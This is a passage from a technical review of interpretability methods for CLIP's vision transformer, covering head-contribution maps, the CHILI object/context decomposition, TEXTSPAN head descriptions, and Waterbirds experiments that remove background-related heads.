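Without any averaging, the last-layer values scored 26.3 on segmentation, slightly more than the contributions, which is hard to reconcile with their poor results in the COCO probes. One possible reason is that some patches respond strongly to every text. This would hurt pointing, which compares patches for the same text, but not segmentation, which compares texts at the same patch. It doesn't explain the values' low region accuracy, though, since that probe also compares texts. The contributions therefore have a clear advantage over the values for finding a named object,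 but not for labelling every patch.

### Localization and faithfulness

The tests so far measure localization, a map's agreement with an area that people have marked. Finding out whether CLIP relies on an object requires a faithful map, one that agrees with what drives the output. An overlap score can't show that a map is faithful, because it compares the map only with an annotation. *Ablation-Corrected Evaluation of Attribution Maps in Echocardiographic Ejection-Fraction Models* (2026) gives an example from heart ultrasound. The maps of two networks overlapped with the heart's ventricle at rates only 18% apart, but the ventricle accounted for three times as much of the prediction in one network as in the other.

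A faithful map can score badly on localization. Suppose CLIP gives an image of a bird in front of a lake a high score for "waterbird" because of the water. A faithful map would highlight the lake and have a low mIoU, while a map that covered the bird would score well but mislead the user.

The opposite problem is harder to notice because comparing the contributions with the bird's outline can't detect it. The positions on the bird may make the largest contributions, while the vectors there contain information about the lake that earlier attention blocks brought in.

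In medical imaging, better localization has not always made heatmaps more faithful. In *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains*, Akter, Dalla Mura and colleagues (2026) trained a brain tumour classifier with an added term that keeps its heatmaps consistent when the scan is flipped or cropped. The highest point of the heatmap then fell inside the tumour in 36% of scans, up from 27%. To measure faithfulness, they removed or restored parts of the scan in order of their heatmap values and recorded how the output changed. One measure improved, one got worse and one stayed the same. These changes were small compared with the variation between test groups, so they don't show a loss of faithfulness either. *Rethinking weakly supervised localization on chest radiographs* (2026) gives stronger evidence. Its maps agreed better with radiologists'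 boxes when the overlap criterion was loose, but agreed less with the effect of covering parts of the image, on all three network designs tested.

Bousselham and colleagues ran both kinds of test on CLIP's position map. They covered ImageNet photographs in steps, up to 90% of the pixels, and recorded the accuracy of a ViT-B/16. If a map is faithful, accuracy should fall sharply when the pixels with the highest values are covered first and stay high when those with the lowest values are covered first. The table gives the area under the accuracy curve for the position map, for their own method LeGrad, and for GradCAM, an older gradient-based method.

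| Map | Highest values covered first (lower is better) | Lowest values covered first (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Position map | 15.10 | 50.92 |
| LeGrad | 15.06 | 50.24 |
| GradCAM | 36.52 | 32.01 |

The position map did as well as LeGrad on the covering test. But on OpenImages, a collection with thousands of categories, its localization score was 9.44 against LeGrad's 48.38. The threshold may again explain part of that gap, since the covering test uses only the order of the pixels and so doesn't depend on a threshold.

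This is good evidence that the position map ranks the parts of an ordinary photograph sensibly. Covering pixels can change what every layer computes, so the test measures total effects, and the map predicts them fairly well even though it includes only direct effects. But in most ImageNet photographs the object is probably also the main evidence for its category, so a map that only located the object would do well too. The averages could hide failures on the less common images in which CLIP relies on the background. Heavily covered photographs also look unlike anything in CLIP's training data, so some of the loss of accuracy may come from their unfamiliarity rather than the missing evidence.

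## How are contributions sorted into object and context?

A position map shows which parts of an image the attention heads used, but some uses of CLIP need a single number. For example, a program that lists the visible parts of a dog needs to measure how much of the score for "tail" comes from a visible tail and how much comes from the presence of a dog, which would normally have one. CHILI (Concept Hallucination Inhibition via Localized Interpretability) computes such a number from the heads' contributions. Kazmierczak and colleagues posted the method in October 2025 and published it in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in January 2026.

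### Testing CLIP for hallucinated concepts

Kazmierczak and colleagues designed CHILI for concept bottleneck models. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (Debole, Barbiero and colleagues, 2026) describes these models as an attempt to combine high performance with interpretability. A model for birds might score an image for "long tail" and "white belly" and infer the species from those scores, which also serve as the explanation for its prediction.

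The first stage used to require people to label the concepts in every training image. With CLIP, they no longer have to, because its score for a concept's name can replace the label. Kazmierczak and colleagues list 29 recent models, 28 of which use CLIP. The concept names often come from a language model prompted to describe what each class looks like, so they are strongly associated with the class from the start.

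*Locality-aware Concept Bottleneck Model* (2025) had already reported that concept bottleneck models without concept labels often respond to unrelated regions. In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?*, Raman et al. (2025) changed features that should be irrelevant to a concept and found that many concept-based models used in practice fail this kind of test.

To test CLIP itself, Kazmierczak and colleagues built triplets of two classes and one concept, such as tiger cat, gondola and "tail". Each triplet needs three groups of images:

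- tiger cats with a visible tail;
- tiger cats without a visible tail;
- gondolas, which have no tail.

If the score for "tail" reflected tails, the first group would score well above the other two. The test used ten triplets from ImageNet, with part outlines from the PartImageNet++ dataset; nine from MonumAI, a set of 908 photographs of monuments in four architectural styles; and ten from CUB, which covers 200 bird species. The images were sampled at random ten times. The failure rate is the share of cases in which images of the first class scored higher without the concept than with it.

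| Dataset | First class, concept present | First class, concept absent | Second class | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MonumAI | 18.16 | 18.09 | 16.71 | 0.40 |
| CUB | 15.58 | 15.61 | 12.73 | 0.50 |
| ImageNet | 19.35 | 19.18 | 14.82 | 0.40 |

The presence of the concept changed the average score by at most 0.17, while changing the class lowered it by 1.38 to 4.36. CLIP's score for a part therefore mostly reflects the class of the object in the picture. Chance alone would give a failure rate of 0.50, and with so few triplets, the difference between 0.40 and 0.50 means little.

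The test probably makes CLIP look somewhat worse than it is. Kazmierczak and colleagues point out that the images without the concept include many more close-ups, which tend to raise the score. A close-up of a cat's face, for instance, leaves out the tail but shows the cat clearly. The labels for CUB are less certain than the others because CUB has no outlines of the relevant parts. They used an object detector to draw boxes around the parts instead, so a white belly that the detector missed may have counted as absent.

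### From head maps to an object score

CHILI starts from the contribution maps A(l,h) for the text that names the concept. Its first step applies a median filter of size 3, which replaces each value with the median of the 3 × 3 block around it. This is meant to remove high-norm tokens, which store information about the whole image and whose place on the map is therefore uninformative. If f stands for the filter, the map divides into

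A(l,h) = f(A(l,h)) + [A(l,h) − f(A(l,h))]

Kazmierczak and colleagues call the part in square brackets the pseudo-register part, and they leave it out of both the object and context scores.

The median filter can remove small objects as well as high-norm tokens. In a 3 × 3 block centred on a line one patch wide, the line fills only three of the nine places, so the median comes from the surroundings and the line disappears. A thin tail or a beak that covers a single patch would also disappear. Anything two patches wide mostly survives, except at its ends and corners.

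The second step measures how well each head's map covers the concept. It needs a probing dataset with masks. For every training image, Kazmierczak and colleagues choose one concept at random from those present and take its mask. They mark every position where the filtered map exceeds its own mean, and compute the IoU of the marked area and the mask. The head's weight is

w(l,h) = E[1 − exp(−α · IoU)]

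where E is the average over the probing dataset and α is a constant that they choose (not one of the attention weights, which have the same symbol). The weight is 0 for a head that never overlaps with the masks and rises towards 1 as the overlap grows.

For the same average IoU, the exponential gives a higher weight to a head whose IoU is consistent across images. Suppose α = 5 and one head has an IoU of 0.3 on every image, while another has 0.6 on half of the images and 0 on the rest. Both average 0.3, but the first head gets a weight of 0.78 and the second gets 0.48.

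In the last step, the weight splits each filtered map into two parts:

A_object(l,h) = w(l,h) · f(A(l,h))

A_context(l,h) = (1 − w(l,h)) · f(A(l,h))

Adding up the first part over all heads and positions gives the object score, and adding up the second gives the context score. With all terms divided by the lengths of the two vectors, the full account of the CLIP score is

S = S_object + S_context + S_filtered + remainder

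Kazmierczak and colleagues leave S_filtered, the total of what the filter removed, out of the sum. The equation then holds only if the remainder includes S_filtered, so the remainder is no longer necessarily small. The remainder also has to include the class token's attention to itself.

How much of a score counts as object depends heavily on α, as the weights for two levels of overlap show:

| IoU on every image | α = 1 | α = 5 | α = 10 |
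|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.39 | 0.63 |
| 0.3 | 0.26 | 0.78 | 0.95 |

Most of what either head contributes is classed as context when α = 1 and as object when α = 10. Kazmierczak and colleagues do not report their α or the size of their vision transformer. A statement such as "60% of this score comes from the object" would therefore have no fixed meaning under CHILI, though one can still compare two images' object scores if they are calculated with the same weights.

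The weights also depend on the size of the masks. A head that marks half of the patches at random has an expected IoU of about 0.2 with an object that fills a quarter of the image, and an IoU of 0.2 gives a weight of 0.63 at α = 5. A head that marks 80 patches, including all four patches of a beak, has an IoU of only 0.05 with the beak, and its weight would be 0.22.

### Weighting heads or cutting along a mask

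Kazmierczak and colleagues sort contributions with weights that apply to whole heads. Adding up the contributions inside and outside the object's outline separately would be simpler and would match their definitions of object and context.

The two-patch example from the derivation of the contributions shows how much the rules can differ. Head 1 contributed 0.10 from the object patch and 0.02 from the background patch, and head 2 contributed 0.03 and 0.09. Suppose head 1 has a weight of 0.8, head 2 has a weight of 0.2, and the filter changes nothing.

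| | Object patch | Background patch | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mask rule, object | 0.13 | 0 | 0.13 |
| Mask rule, context | 0 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| CHILI, object | 0.086 | 0.034 | 0.12 |
| CHILI, context | 0.044 | 0.076 | 0.12 |

The sums are close, but more than a quarter of CHILI's object score comes from the background patch. That patch contributes 0.8 × 0.02 through head 1 and 0.2 × 0.09 through head 2, or 0.034 in total. The object itself contributes 0.044 to the context score.

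Within a single head, the object map and the context map have the same shape, since both are multiples of the same filtered map. If a head responds to a dog's tail and to the grass, its object map shows the tail and the grass in the same proportion as its context map. The two maps differ only after many heads are added up with different weights.

For the scores, location drops out altogether once the weights are fixed. Leaving the filter aside, the object score is

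S_object = Σ w(l,h) · ⟨c_head(l,h), t⟩ / (‖v‖ ‖t‖)

where c_head(l,h) is everything that one head writes, from all positions together. If the two patches in the example exchanged their values within each head, the mask rule's object score would fall from 0.13 to 0.11, and CHILI's would stay at 0.12. The object score is in effect a CLIP score in which some heads count for less than others. The positions matter only beforehand, during calibration.

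CHILI uses masks only to set the weights, so that it can then score images nobody has annotated. The mask rule needs an outline for every concept in every new image, and that outline already shows whether the concept is present. For an image without a tail, the mask would be empty and the object score would be zero by definition, so the rule would pass the hallucination test without revealing anything about CLIP. CHILI's need for masks is still a drawback, because CLIP's appeal for concept bottleneck models was that it made such annotation unnecessary.

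If a head carried information about the lake from positions on the bird, the mask rule would assign that information to the bird. Head weighting could instead move most of it to the context by giving the head a low weight. But the head could just as well receive a high weight, because the calibration gives higher weights to heads whose maps cover the object, whatever information they carry.

Neither version has a separate term for the background. When the text is "tail", the context includes both the rest of the dog and the lawn, so a large context score could come from either. The mask rule can easily separate them with a second outline around the whole dog, which divides the sum into tail, rest of the dog, and lawn. CHILI would need a second set of weights calibrated on whole animals, and even then, subtracting one object score from the other would not isolate a region, since both scores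 include contributions from all over the image.

### Does the object score detect the concept?

Kazmierczak and colleagues used the triplets again to test whether the object score separates images of the first class with the concept from those without it. They measured this with the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen image with the concept scores higher than a randomly chosen one without it. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance level, and 1 is perfect separation.

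| Score | MonumAI | ImageNet | CUB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw CLIP score | 0.550 | 0.495 | 0.485 |
| Filtered-out part | 0.548 | 0.495 | 0.487 |
| LTC | 0.555 | 0.566 | 0.532 |
| CHILI object score | 0.587 | 0.596 | 0.533 |

LTC, the strongest baseline, comes from *Debiasing CLIP* (2025) and corrects individual heads. CHILI has the highest value on all three datasets, and on ImageNet it improves on the raw score by 0.101. Even on ImageNet, it would rank the image with the concept first in only about 60 of 100 pairs, compared with 50 by chance. Its lead over LTC on CUB is 0.001, which is surely too small to be meaningful with ten triplets.

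Kazmierczak and colleagues say that the context score also detects concepts poorly, but they give no number for it. The number matters for the claim that CHILI disentangles object from context, because the weights would have separated very little if the context score reached, for example, 0.57 on ImageNet. They do report results for the filtered-out part, which performs almost exactly like the raw score. They take this as a sign that high-norm tokens carry information that is not tied to a place and is prone to hallucination. But the filter also removes thin objects and corners, so the result is not specific to those tokens.

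### Segmentation and classification

For segmentation, Kazmierczak and colleagues summed the object maps of all heads and compared the result with the ordinary position map. They call the position map "Concept Attention", but it is unrelated to the *ConceptAttention* method for image generators. They tested both maps on whole ImageNet objects (class level) and on parts of them (concept level).

| Map | Pixel accuracy (%) | mIoU | mAP |
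|---|---|---|---|
| Class level, position map | 76.78 | 57.14 | 82.89 |
| Class level, CHILI | 78.79 | 60.22 | 84.86 |
| Concept level, position map | 70.86 | 46.17 | 87.65 |
| Concept level, CHILI | 71.76 | 47.74 | 88.38 |

CHILI gains 3.1 points of mIoU on whole objects and 1.6 on parts, and the parts are what a concept bottleneck model needs. An improvement was expected, because CHILI gives the most weight to the heads whose maps overlap best with human masks, and the test also measures overlap with human masks. The position map isn't weighted using masks. The mAP also rises, by 2.0 points on objects and 0.7 on parts, so the gain isn't due only to the choice of threshold.

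The comparison with older methods is less reliable. For six of them, Kazmierczak and colleagues list the same figures that Gandelsman and colleagues published in 2023, but they give 57.14 for the position map, where the original was 54.50. They may have copied the older results and computed only the last two rows themselves, perhaps with another model or other images. Their text also mislabels two of the gains. The 8.5-point gain over GradCAM is in pixel accuracy, not mIoU, and the 19.6-point gain over the rollout method is in mIoU, not mAP.

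Finally, they built concept bottleneck models on the object score instead of the full CLIP score. Accuracy fell from 73.55 to 72.80% on ImageNet, from 74.67 to 74.34% on MonumAI, and from 65.05 to 64.90% on CUB. To explain a prediction, they compute each concept's contribution with DeepSHAP, a standard attribution method, and show the object maps of the five most important concepts. A user can see, for example, which concepts led to the prediction "Orchard Oriole" and where the model located them in the image.

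They interpret the tiny loss of accuracy on CUB as evidence that bird classification depends mostly on the object. But the object score is also worst at detecting concepts on CUB, with an AUROC of 0.533. A score that still contained most of the context would also lose little accuracy, and it would still indicate tails that aren't visible. I see no way to rule this out from the accuracy figures, which are compatible with both explanations.

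Models trained to localize concepts are an alternative when the extra training is feasible. *SL-CBM* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) adds terms to the training loss that make the concept maps more local, and reports substantially more faithful maps at competitive accuracy. *Locality-aware Concept Bottleneck Model* uses a learned prototype for each concept. CHILI trains only the second stage, which every concept bottleneck model has.

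### The part played by the text

CHILI changes how much each head counts but not the text vector, where some of the hallucination may originate. In *Disentangling Hallucinations*, Bilgiç, Caramiaux and colleagues (2026) examined maps that highlight a dog when the text is "cat", a problem they say CHILI does not address. Gianni Franchi is an author of both papers.

Their argument is short. Let a and b be the text vectors of two concepts, both of length 1, and let s be their cosine similarity. Then b = s · a + u, where u is perpendicular to a. A contribution map is linear in the text vector, so

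map for b = s · (map for a) + map for u

The map for "cat" therefore contains a copy of the map for "dog", scaled by s. Among the names of ImageNet's 1,000 classes the average similarity is 0.59, and no pair of names has a similarity of zero. The same holds for each head separately, which means that reweighting heads can't remove the copy. (CHILI's median filter isn't linear, but it does nothing to separate the two texts either.)

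The equation alone does not prove that the copy will be visible, since the map for u can cancel it. Part of the 0.59 is probably also common to all texts, and subtracting an average text vector, as Gandelsman and colleagues do for their position maps, would remove much of that part. Bilgiç and colleagues go further by repeatedly picking the competing text closest to what is left of the query and removing that text's direction from it. This could be risky for parts of objects, because a "tail" vector stripped of everything it shares with "dog" and "cat" may no longer describe a tail well.

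*Do Vision Encoders Truly Explain Object Hallucination?* (2026) also attributes less of the problem to the image encoder. It reports that including text vectors for individual nouns in the score made CLIP much better at recognizing captions with invented objects, raising accuracy on a benchmark of such captions by 39.6% without further training. The image vector evidently contained information about the objects that comparing it with the whole caption did not reveal. However, captions with wrong objects are an easier case than hidden tails, because the wrong object usually has no close connection with the picture.

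### Does each head have one role?

Kazmierczak and colleagues concede that the separation is incomplete and name two assumptions as likely reasons. They neglect indirect effects, and they assume that attention heads are not polysemantic, meaning that no head serves several unrelated functions. They call the second assumption "somewhat reductive". CHILI depends on it because each head has one weight for all images and concepts. A head that reliably detects wheels but never detects tails gets a middling weight, which is too low for wheels and too high for tails.

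The main support for the assumption comes from TEXTSPAN, the procedure Gandelsman and colleagues use to describe heads. It collects a head's outputs for many images and searches a pool of 3,498 sentences for the one whose direction explains the most variance in those outputs. It then removes that direction and searches again. For some heads, the sentences it finds share a subject. One head's first five sentences are all about numbers, such as "Image with six subjects" and "The number fifteen", and other heads have lists of colours, textures or places.

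With 60 sentences per head and all other terms replaced by their averages, accuracy on ImageNet was 72.77%, against 75.25% for the intact model. This is little evidence of whether heads are simple, because 60 sentences can cover nearly all of the 64 directions available to a head. The lists may also be more uniform because of how the pool of sentences was built. Gandelsman and colleagues first looked at what kinds of description turned up, then had ChatGPT write more sentences of those kinds, including more colours.

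Many heads have no such theme. Gandelsman and colleagues suggest that such a head may have no coherent role, that the pool may lack the right sentence, or that several heads may have a role only in combination. The last possibility would be a particular problem for CHILI, because it rates each head by that head's map alone.

*Grad-ECLIP* (2025), which computes heatmaps for CLIP from gradients, shows that heads in the same layer highlight different regions for the text "dog", including some outside the dog. Heads therefore specialize to some extent, but each head need not have a single role. In CLIP's ResNet encoder, Bu and Gandelsman found heads whose best descriptions have no apparent connection to each other, such as "musicians", "motorcycles" and "archery". When they split the heads' output by neuron, some of the much smaller pieces still responded to unrelated images.

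*Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits* (2026), which studies how CLIP processes written words, also assumes a division of labour among heads, but its assumption is weaker than CHILI's. It extracts features from the heads' outputs and confines each feature to a single head, so a shape recognized by one head and a word recognized by another can't merge into one feature. A head may still have many features, whereas CHILI requires everything a head does to belong to one category, either object or context.

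One could relax this requirement by weighting smaller units. Gentile, Dall'Asen and colleagues (2026), in *From Weights to Concepts*, split the combined value and output matrix of each head by singular value decomposition. For a head in ViT-L/14 this gives 64 pairs of directions, one that the head reads from the residual stream and one that it writes in response:

W(l,h) = Σⱼ σⱼ · vⱼ uⱼᵀ

Here uⱼ is the direction read, vⱼ the direction written, and σⱼ the strength of the connection. Each contribution c(i,l,h) divides into 64 terms, one for each j. The directions are often easy to name. In one head, the strongest direction matches a combination of texts such as "pink red" and "red telephone", and in another it matches "winterwear" and "barren trees in winter". Gentile and colleagues could strengthen or suppress single directions without changing the rest of the head. A version of CHILI with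 one weight per direction would have 24,576 weights in ViT-L/14 instead of 384, and would need enough masks to estimate them.

Whether a contribution belongs to the object or the context depends on the image and the text, so even perfectly specialized directions would not be enough to sort contributions. For example, a direction for "green" responds to both a green parrot and the leaves behind it. When the text is "parrot", the first response belongs to the object and the second to the background, so no fixed weight on that direction is right for both.

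## Which heads respond to the background, and what happens when they are removed?

If some heads specialize in the background, removing them should make CLIP depend less on it. Several groups have tried this, and accuracy often improved. Interpreting these results requires knowing how they removed the heads, because "ablation" can refer to two different operations.

### Deleting a term or silencing a head

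Deleting a head's term c_head(l,h) from the finished sum, or replacing it with its average, measures the head's direct effect. Removing the head's output while the network is running measures its total effect, because later blocks can change their outputs in response.

Suppose a head in layer 22 responds to lakes. It writes to all 257 positions, but only what it writes to the class token appears in the sum. If a researcher deletes that term, the patch positions still contain what the head wrote there, and heads in layers 23 and 24 can carry it to the class token. Silencing the head during the run removes both the term and this indirect contribution. For a head in layer 24, the two operations still differ slightly, because that layer's MLP block reads the class token after the heads have written to it.

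Silencing a head gives later blocks vectors unlike those they were trained on, and some of these blocks may compensate for the missing head (self-repair). A change in accuracy can therefore come from changes in later blocks as well as from the loss of the head's own contribution.

### How TEXTSPAN describes a head

To remove background heads, one first has to find them. Gandelsman and colleagues did this with TEXTSPAN, which goes through these steps for each head:

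1. Collect the head's output c_head for many images, and project the vectors of all texts in the pool onto the space that these outputs span.
2. Take the inner product of every text with every output. For each text, compute the variance of these values across the images, and pick the text with the highest variance.
3. Subtract from every output x its component along the chosen text r, so that x becomes x − (⟨x, r⟩ / ‖r‖²) · r. Do the same to every text vector.
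4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the list is long enough.

For example, suppose a head's outputs for four images are (3, 1), (3, −1), (−3, 1) and (−3, −1). The pool contains "lake" with the vector (1, 0), "beach" with (0.8, 0.6) and "night" with (0, 1). The variances are 9 for "lake", 6.12 for "beach" and 1 for "night", so TEXTSPAN picks "lake". After the subtraction, the outputs differ only in their second entry, and "beach" becomes (0, 0.6). The variances are now 0.36 for "beach" and 1 for "night", so TEXTSPAN picks "night" next instead of "beach", because "lake" already covers most of what "beach" described.

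The procedure greedily picks the best text at each step, which may not produce the best list overall. Its descriptions cover how a head's output varies between images and leave out any part of the output that is the same for every image. They also have no sign, so an output that varies along "A photo of a woman" may point towards that text for some images and away from it for others.

The table shows the first three descriptions for five heads of ViT-L/14. The papers count layers and heads from zero, so L22H2 is the third head of the 23rd layer.

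| Head | First descriptions | Apparent role |
|---|---|---|
| L21H11 | Arizona desert; Alberta, Canada; Rio de Janeiro | Geographical location |
| L22H2 | Urban park greenery; cozy home interior; urban subway station | Type of place |
| L22H1 | Semicircular arch; isosceles triangle; oval | Shape |
| L22H11 | Charcoal gray; sepia-toned photograph; white backdrop | Color |
| L21H6 | Italian pizzerias; motorsport race; urban street fashion | None obvious |

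*Pruning the Paradox* (Madasu, Lal and Howard, 2025) measures how uniform such lists are. ChatGPT named a concept for each head from its first five descriptions, and three other language models judged whether each description fitted the concept. The head's score is the number of descriptions that all three accepted. A head with nearly the same list as L21H6 was labelled "Professions" and scored 0 or 1. A head described by five kinds of people scored 5.

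### Removing the location heads

Waterbirds has four groups of images, since both waterbirds and landbirds appear on water and on land. The usual measure is worst-group accuracy, the lowest accuracy among the four groups. A model that relied only on the background would misclassify almost every image in the two groups where the bird and background don't match.

Gandelsman and colleagues read the TEXTSPAN descriptions, manually picked out the heads associated with geographical location and type of place, and mean-ablated those heads' direct terms. As a control, they ablated ten random heads, repeated this five times, and reported the best result.

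In ViT-L/14, removing the location heads raised worst-group accuracy from 47.7% to 72.9%, while removing the best random choice of heads raised it to 57.7%. The gains from removing the location heads were smaller in ViT-B/16, from 45.6% to 57.5% (52.3% for random heads), and in ViT-H/14, from 37.2% to 43.3% (37.0% for random heads).

The accuracy of each group gives a clearer picture than the worst group alone:

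| Bird and background | ViT-L/14 before (%) | ViT-L/14 after (%) | ViT-H/14 before (%) | ViT-H/14 after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbird on water | 93.1 | 92.1 | 69.8 | 62.3 |
| Waterbird on land | 66.2 | 77.8 | 37.2 | 43.3 |
| Landbird on water | 47.7 | 72.9 | 71.0 | 87.9 |
| Landbird on land | 94.8 | 94.9 | 96.4 | 98.0 |

Removing the location heads roughly halved the effect of the background, measured as the difference in accuracy between the same kind of bird on the two backgrounds. In ViT-L/14, the difference fell from 47.1 to 22.0 points for landbirds and from 26.9 to 14.3 for waterbirds. The reduction was similar in ViT-H/14, from 25.4 to 10.1 points for landbirds and from 32.6 to 19.0 for waterbirds. This improvement is hard to see in worst-group accuracy because ViT-H/14 also has a general bias towards the "landbird" label, which the removal did not correct.

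About half of the background's effect in ViT-L/14 remained after the location heads were ablated. Some of it may come from heads without a location label, and some from what the location heads wrote at the patch positions, which this kind of ablation leaves in place. The dataset may also contribute, because some of the original background photographs contain birds, so an image labelled "landbird" may also show a duck.

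Balasubramanian and colleagues therefore rebuilt Waterbirds without such backgrounds. In each model they tested, they selected the ten components most strongly associated with location but not with birds, and replaced each component's direct contribution with its average over the dataset. Worst-group accuracy rose significantly in every model, so the benefit doesn't depend on the faulty images.

### Why did a later study find a smaller gain?

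Yeo, Mao and colleagues repeated the removal of location heads for *Debiasing CLIP*, the 2025 paper that introduced LTC. In ViT-L/14 they measured a worst-group accuracy of 61.8%, 11 points below the original result. The table compares the two studies on all three models.

| Model | Gandelsman and colleagues | Gain | *Debiasing CLIP* | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 45.6 → 57.5 | 11.9 | 49.7 → 62.3 | 12.6 |
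| ViT-L/14 | 47.7 → 72.9 | 25.2 | 44.5 → 61.8 | 17.3 |
| ViT-H/14 | 37.2 → 43.3 | 6.1 | 50.3 → 58.7 | 8.4 |

The two studies' results differ by as much as 13 points for ViT-H/14 even before any heads are removed, so the studies must have used different texts, image preparation or model weights. Yeo and colleagues used the text "A photo of a [class]", while the original paper gives "An image of a {class}" as a general example.

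These differences can explain the 3.2 points between the starting values for ViT-L/14, but probably not the remaining 8 points. The most likely reason for those is the choice of heads. Both groups selected heads by reading lists of descriptions, and Yeo and colleagues warn that different people may label the same head differently. Many lists are ambiguous. For example, the list for L22H12 begins with the Namib Desert and an ocean sunset, and the list for L21H8 with a coffee shop, a music store and a news anchor. A few such labelling decisions could easily change the result, because the method depends on a small number of heads.

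The replacement value is another possible but unlikely cause, because Yeo and colleagues found no difference between replacing the location heads' terms with their average and replacing them with zero. The choice could matter in principle. Suppose the remaining heads favour "landbird" by 0.01, and the location heads favour "waterbird" by 0.015 on average. Using the average leaves the image classified as a waterbird, while using zero changes the classification to landbird.

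### Locate-Then-Correct

LTC (Locate-Then-Correct) finds heads without hand labelling by comparing CLIP's right and wrong predictions on images whose object and background don't match, such as landbirds on water. When CLIP gets such an image wrong, the heads that respond to the background have probably outweighed those that respond to the bird, and the opposite is probably true when it gets the image right.

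For each image, LTC computes how much each head's direct term favours one class over the other:

V(l,h) = ⟨c_head(l,h), t_y⟩ − ⟨c_head(l,h), t_ȳ⟩

Here y is the class CLIP predicted and ȳ is the other class. Elsewhere the paper sets y to the correct class, but only the predicted class fits its explanation. LTC selects the head with the largest value for each image. It then counts how often each head was selected, separately for wrong and right predictions.

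Suppose head A comes top in 60% of the wrong predictions and 20% of the right ones, head B comes top in 20% of the wrong and 60% of the right, and head C comes top in 20% of both. LTC treats A as a spurious head because its share is 40 points higher among the wrong predictions, treats B as a class head because its share is 40 points higher among the right ones, and ignores C. To filter out noise, LTC requires the difference to be larger than one divided by the number of heads that ever came top, which is a third in this example, or about 33 points.

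LTC then replaces the spurious heads' direct terms with their averages and strengthens the class heads. For the strengthening, GPT-4o lists visual differences between waterbirds and landbirds. Each difference gives two texts, and subtracting one text vector from the other gives a direction u. The class head's output z changes to

z + (⟨z, u⟩ / ⟨u, u⟩) · u

which doubles the part of z that lies along u. Both steps change only terms in the final sum, so no later layer responds to them.

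The table gives worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds, all from *Debiasing CLIP*.

| Method | ViT-B/16 (%) | ViT-L/14 (%) | ViT-H/14 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged CLIP | 49.7 | 44.5 | 50.3 |
| Location heads removed by hand | 62.3 | 61.8 | 58.7 |
| LTC, removal only | 62.5 | 51.8 | 60.5 |
| LTC, strengthening only | 67.3 | 72.9 | 69.7 |
| LTC, both steps | 73.3 | 74.6 | 71.3 |
| Both steps on random heads | 36.9 | 15.2 | 43.1 |

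Most of LTC's gain comes from strengthening the evidence for the bird. In ViT-L/14, strengthening alone added 28.4 points. Removal alone added 7.3, less than half the gain from removing the hand-picked location heads. LTC identified only one spurious head in that model, so other heads probably still supplied background information. The poor results for random heads show that the choice of heads matters, but they don't show how much of the harm came from removal and how much from strengthening.

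Unlike the hand-labelling method, LTC located its heads using bird and background labels for 4,795 images, only 240 of them mismatched. When CLIP predicted the background labels instead, LTC still reached 75.5% in ViT-L/14 and 73.7% in ViT-H/14, but only 61.8% in ViT-B/16.

*Locate then Correct* (LTC), in the version accepted at ICML 2026, claims a gain of over 50% in worst-group accuracy over other training-free methods. The 2025 results do not support that claim for the strongest competitors. In ViT-L/14, a method that corrects the text vectors instead of the heads reached 73.3%, only 1.3 points below LTC, though it fell to 18.1% in ViT-H/14.

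### A test with real habitats

Waterbirds consists of cut-out birds pasted onto backgrounds. CounterAnimal, the other dataset Yeo and colleagues used, has ordinary photographs of animals from 45 ImageNet classes. Its easy part shows the animals in their usual surroundings, such as a polar bear on snow, and its hard part shows them in less common ones, such as grass. CLIP has to choose among all 1,000 ImageNet classes. The table gives the accuracy on the hard part.

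| Method | ViT-B/16 (%) | ViT-L/14 (%) | ViT-H/14 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged CLIP | 54.8 | 66.1 | 72.7 |
| Location heads removed by hand | 52.6 | 62.5 | 71.4 |
| LTC | 55.2 | 66.3 | 73.8 |

Removing the location heads lowered accuracy in all three models, by 3.6 points in ViT-L/14. LTC, using the spurious heads it had found on Waterbirds, raised accuracy by 0.2 to 1.1 points. Even this gain may come from the strengthening step, for which Yeo and colleagues used the easy photographs to find which classes CLIP tends to confuse.

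The paper also reports the gap in accuracy between the easy and hard parts, but Yeo and colleagues evidently calculated it for every method from the unchanged model's accuracy on the easy part. In ViT-L/14, adding each method's gap to its accuracy on the hard part always gives exactly 81.9%, and the other two models show the same pattern. The increase in the gap from 15.8 to 19.4 points after the location heads were removed therefore reflects only the drop in accuracy on the hard part. It doesn't show whether CLIP became more or less dependent on the background.

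The loss probably occurs because the task differs so much from Waterbirds, where CLIP chooses between two classes and half of the test images have a misleading background. With 1,000 classes, even unusual surroundings can rule out many wrong answers, since a photograph of a meadow is unlikely to show a shark or a toaster. The location heads may also carry information about the animals themselves, and removing the heads would discard it too.

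### Encoding the background or linking it to a class

A head that represents water is not necessarily the one that makes CLIP predict "waterbird". To separate the two, Yeo and colleagues had CLIP classify the background instead of the bird. The heads that contributed most to correct answers on this task were different from those that led to the wrong bird predictions.

In ViT-L/14, the main background head was L22H2, whose TEXTSPAN descriptions are about parks, homes and subway stations. The main head behind the wrong bird predictions was L23H14. Its first descriptions mention dogs, soaring birds, swimming fish, bikes and boats, so someone looking for location heads would have passed over it.

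Mean-ablating L22H2 made CLIP much worse at naming the background, while ablating L23H14 had a smaller effect. Ablating L23H14 also did little harm when CLIP had to name both the bird and the background, as in "A photo of a landbird on ocean". Yeo and colleagues conclude that heads like L23H14 encode the association between a background and a class, rather than the background or the class itself.

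To support this, they measured how strongly each word of an image's generated caption matched a head's output. L22H2 matched words such as "forest", "beach" and "lake", and L23H2, a class head, matched names of birds. L23H14 matched both kinds, including "beak", "gull", "lake" and "forest". It may link the two, or it may only carry some information about each. We also can't tell from the direct terms where such a link arises, because an earlier layer may have formed it and L23H14 may only pass it on.

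Whether a head counts as a background head also depends on the task. Yeo and colleagues ran LTC on generated pictures of people at work to recognize occupations regardless of gender. In this task, LTC selected L22H2, the background head for birds, as a class head. An office or a laundry is useful evidence of someone's job. Any method that gives a head one fixed role for all texts, as CHILI's head weights do, would be wrong about L22H2 in one of the two cases.

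### Silencing heads while the network runs

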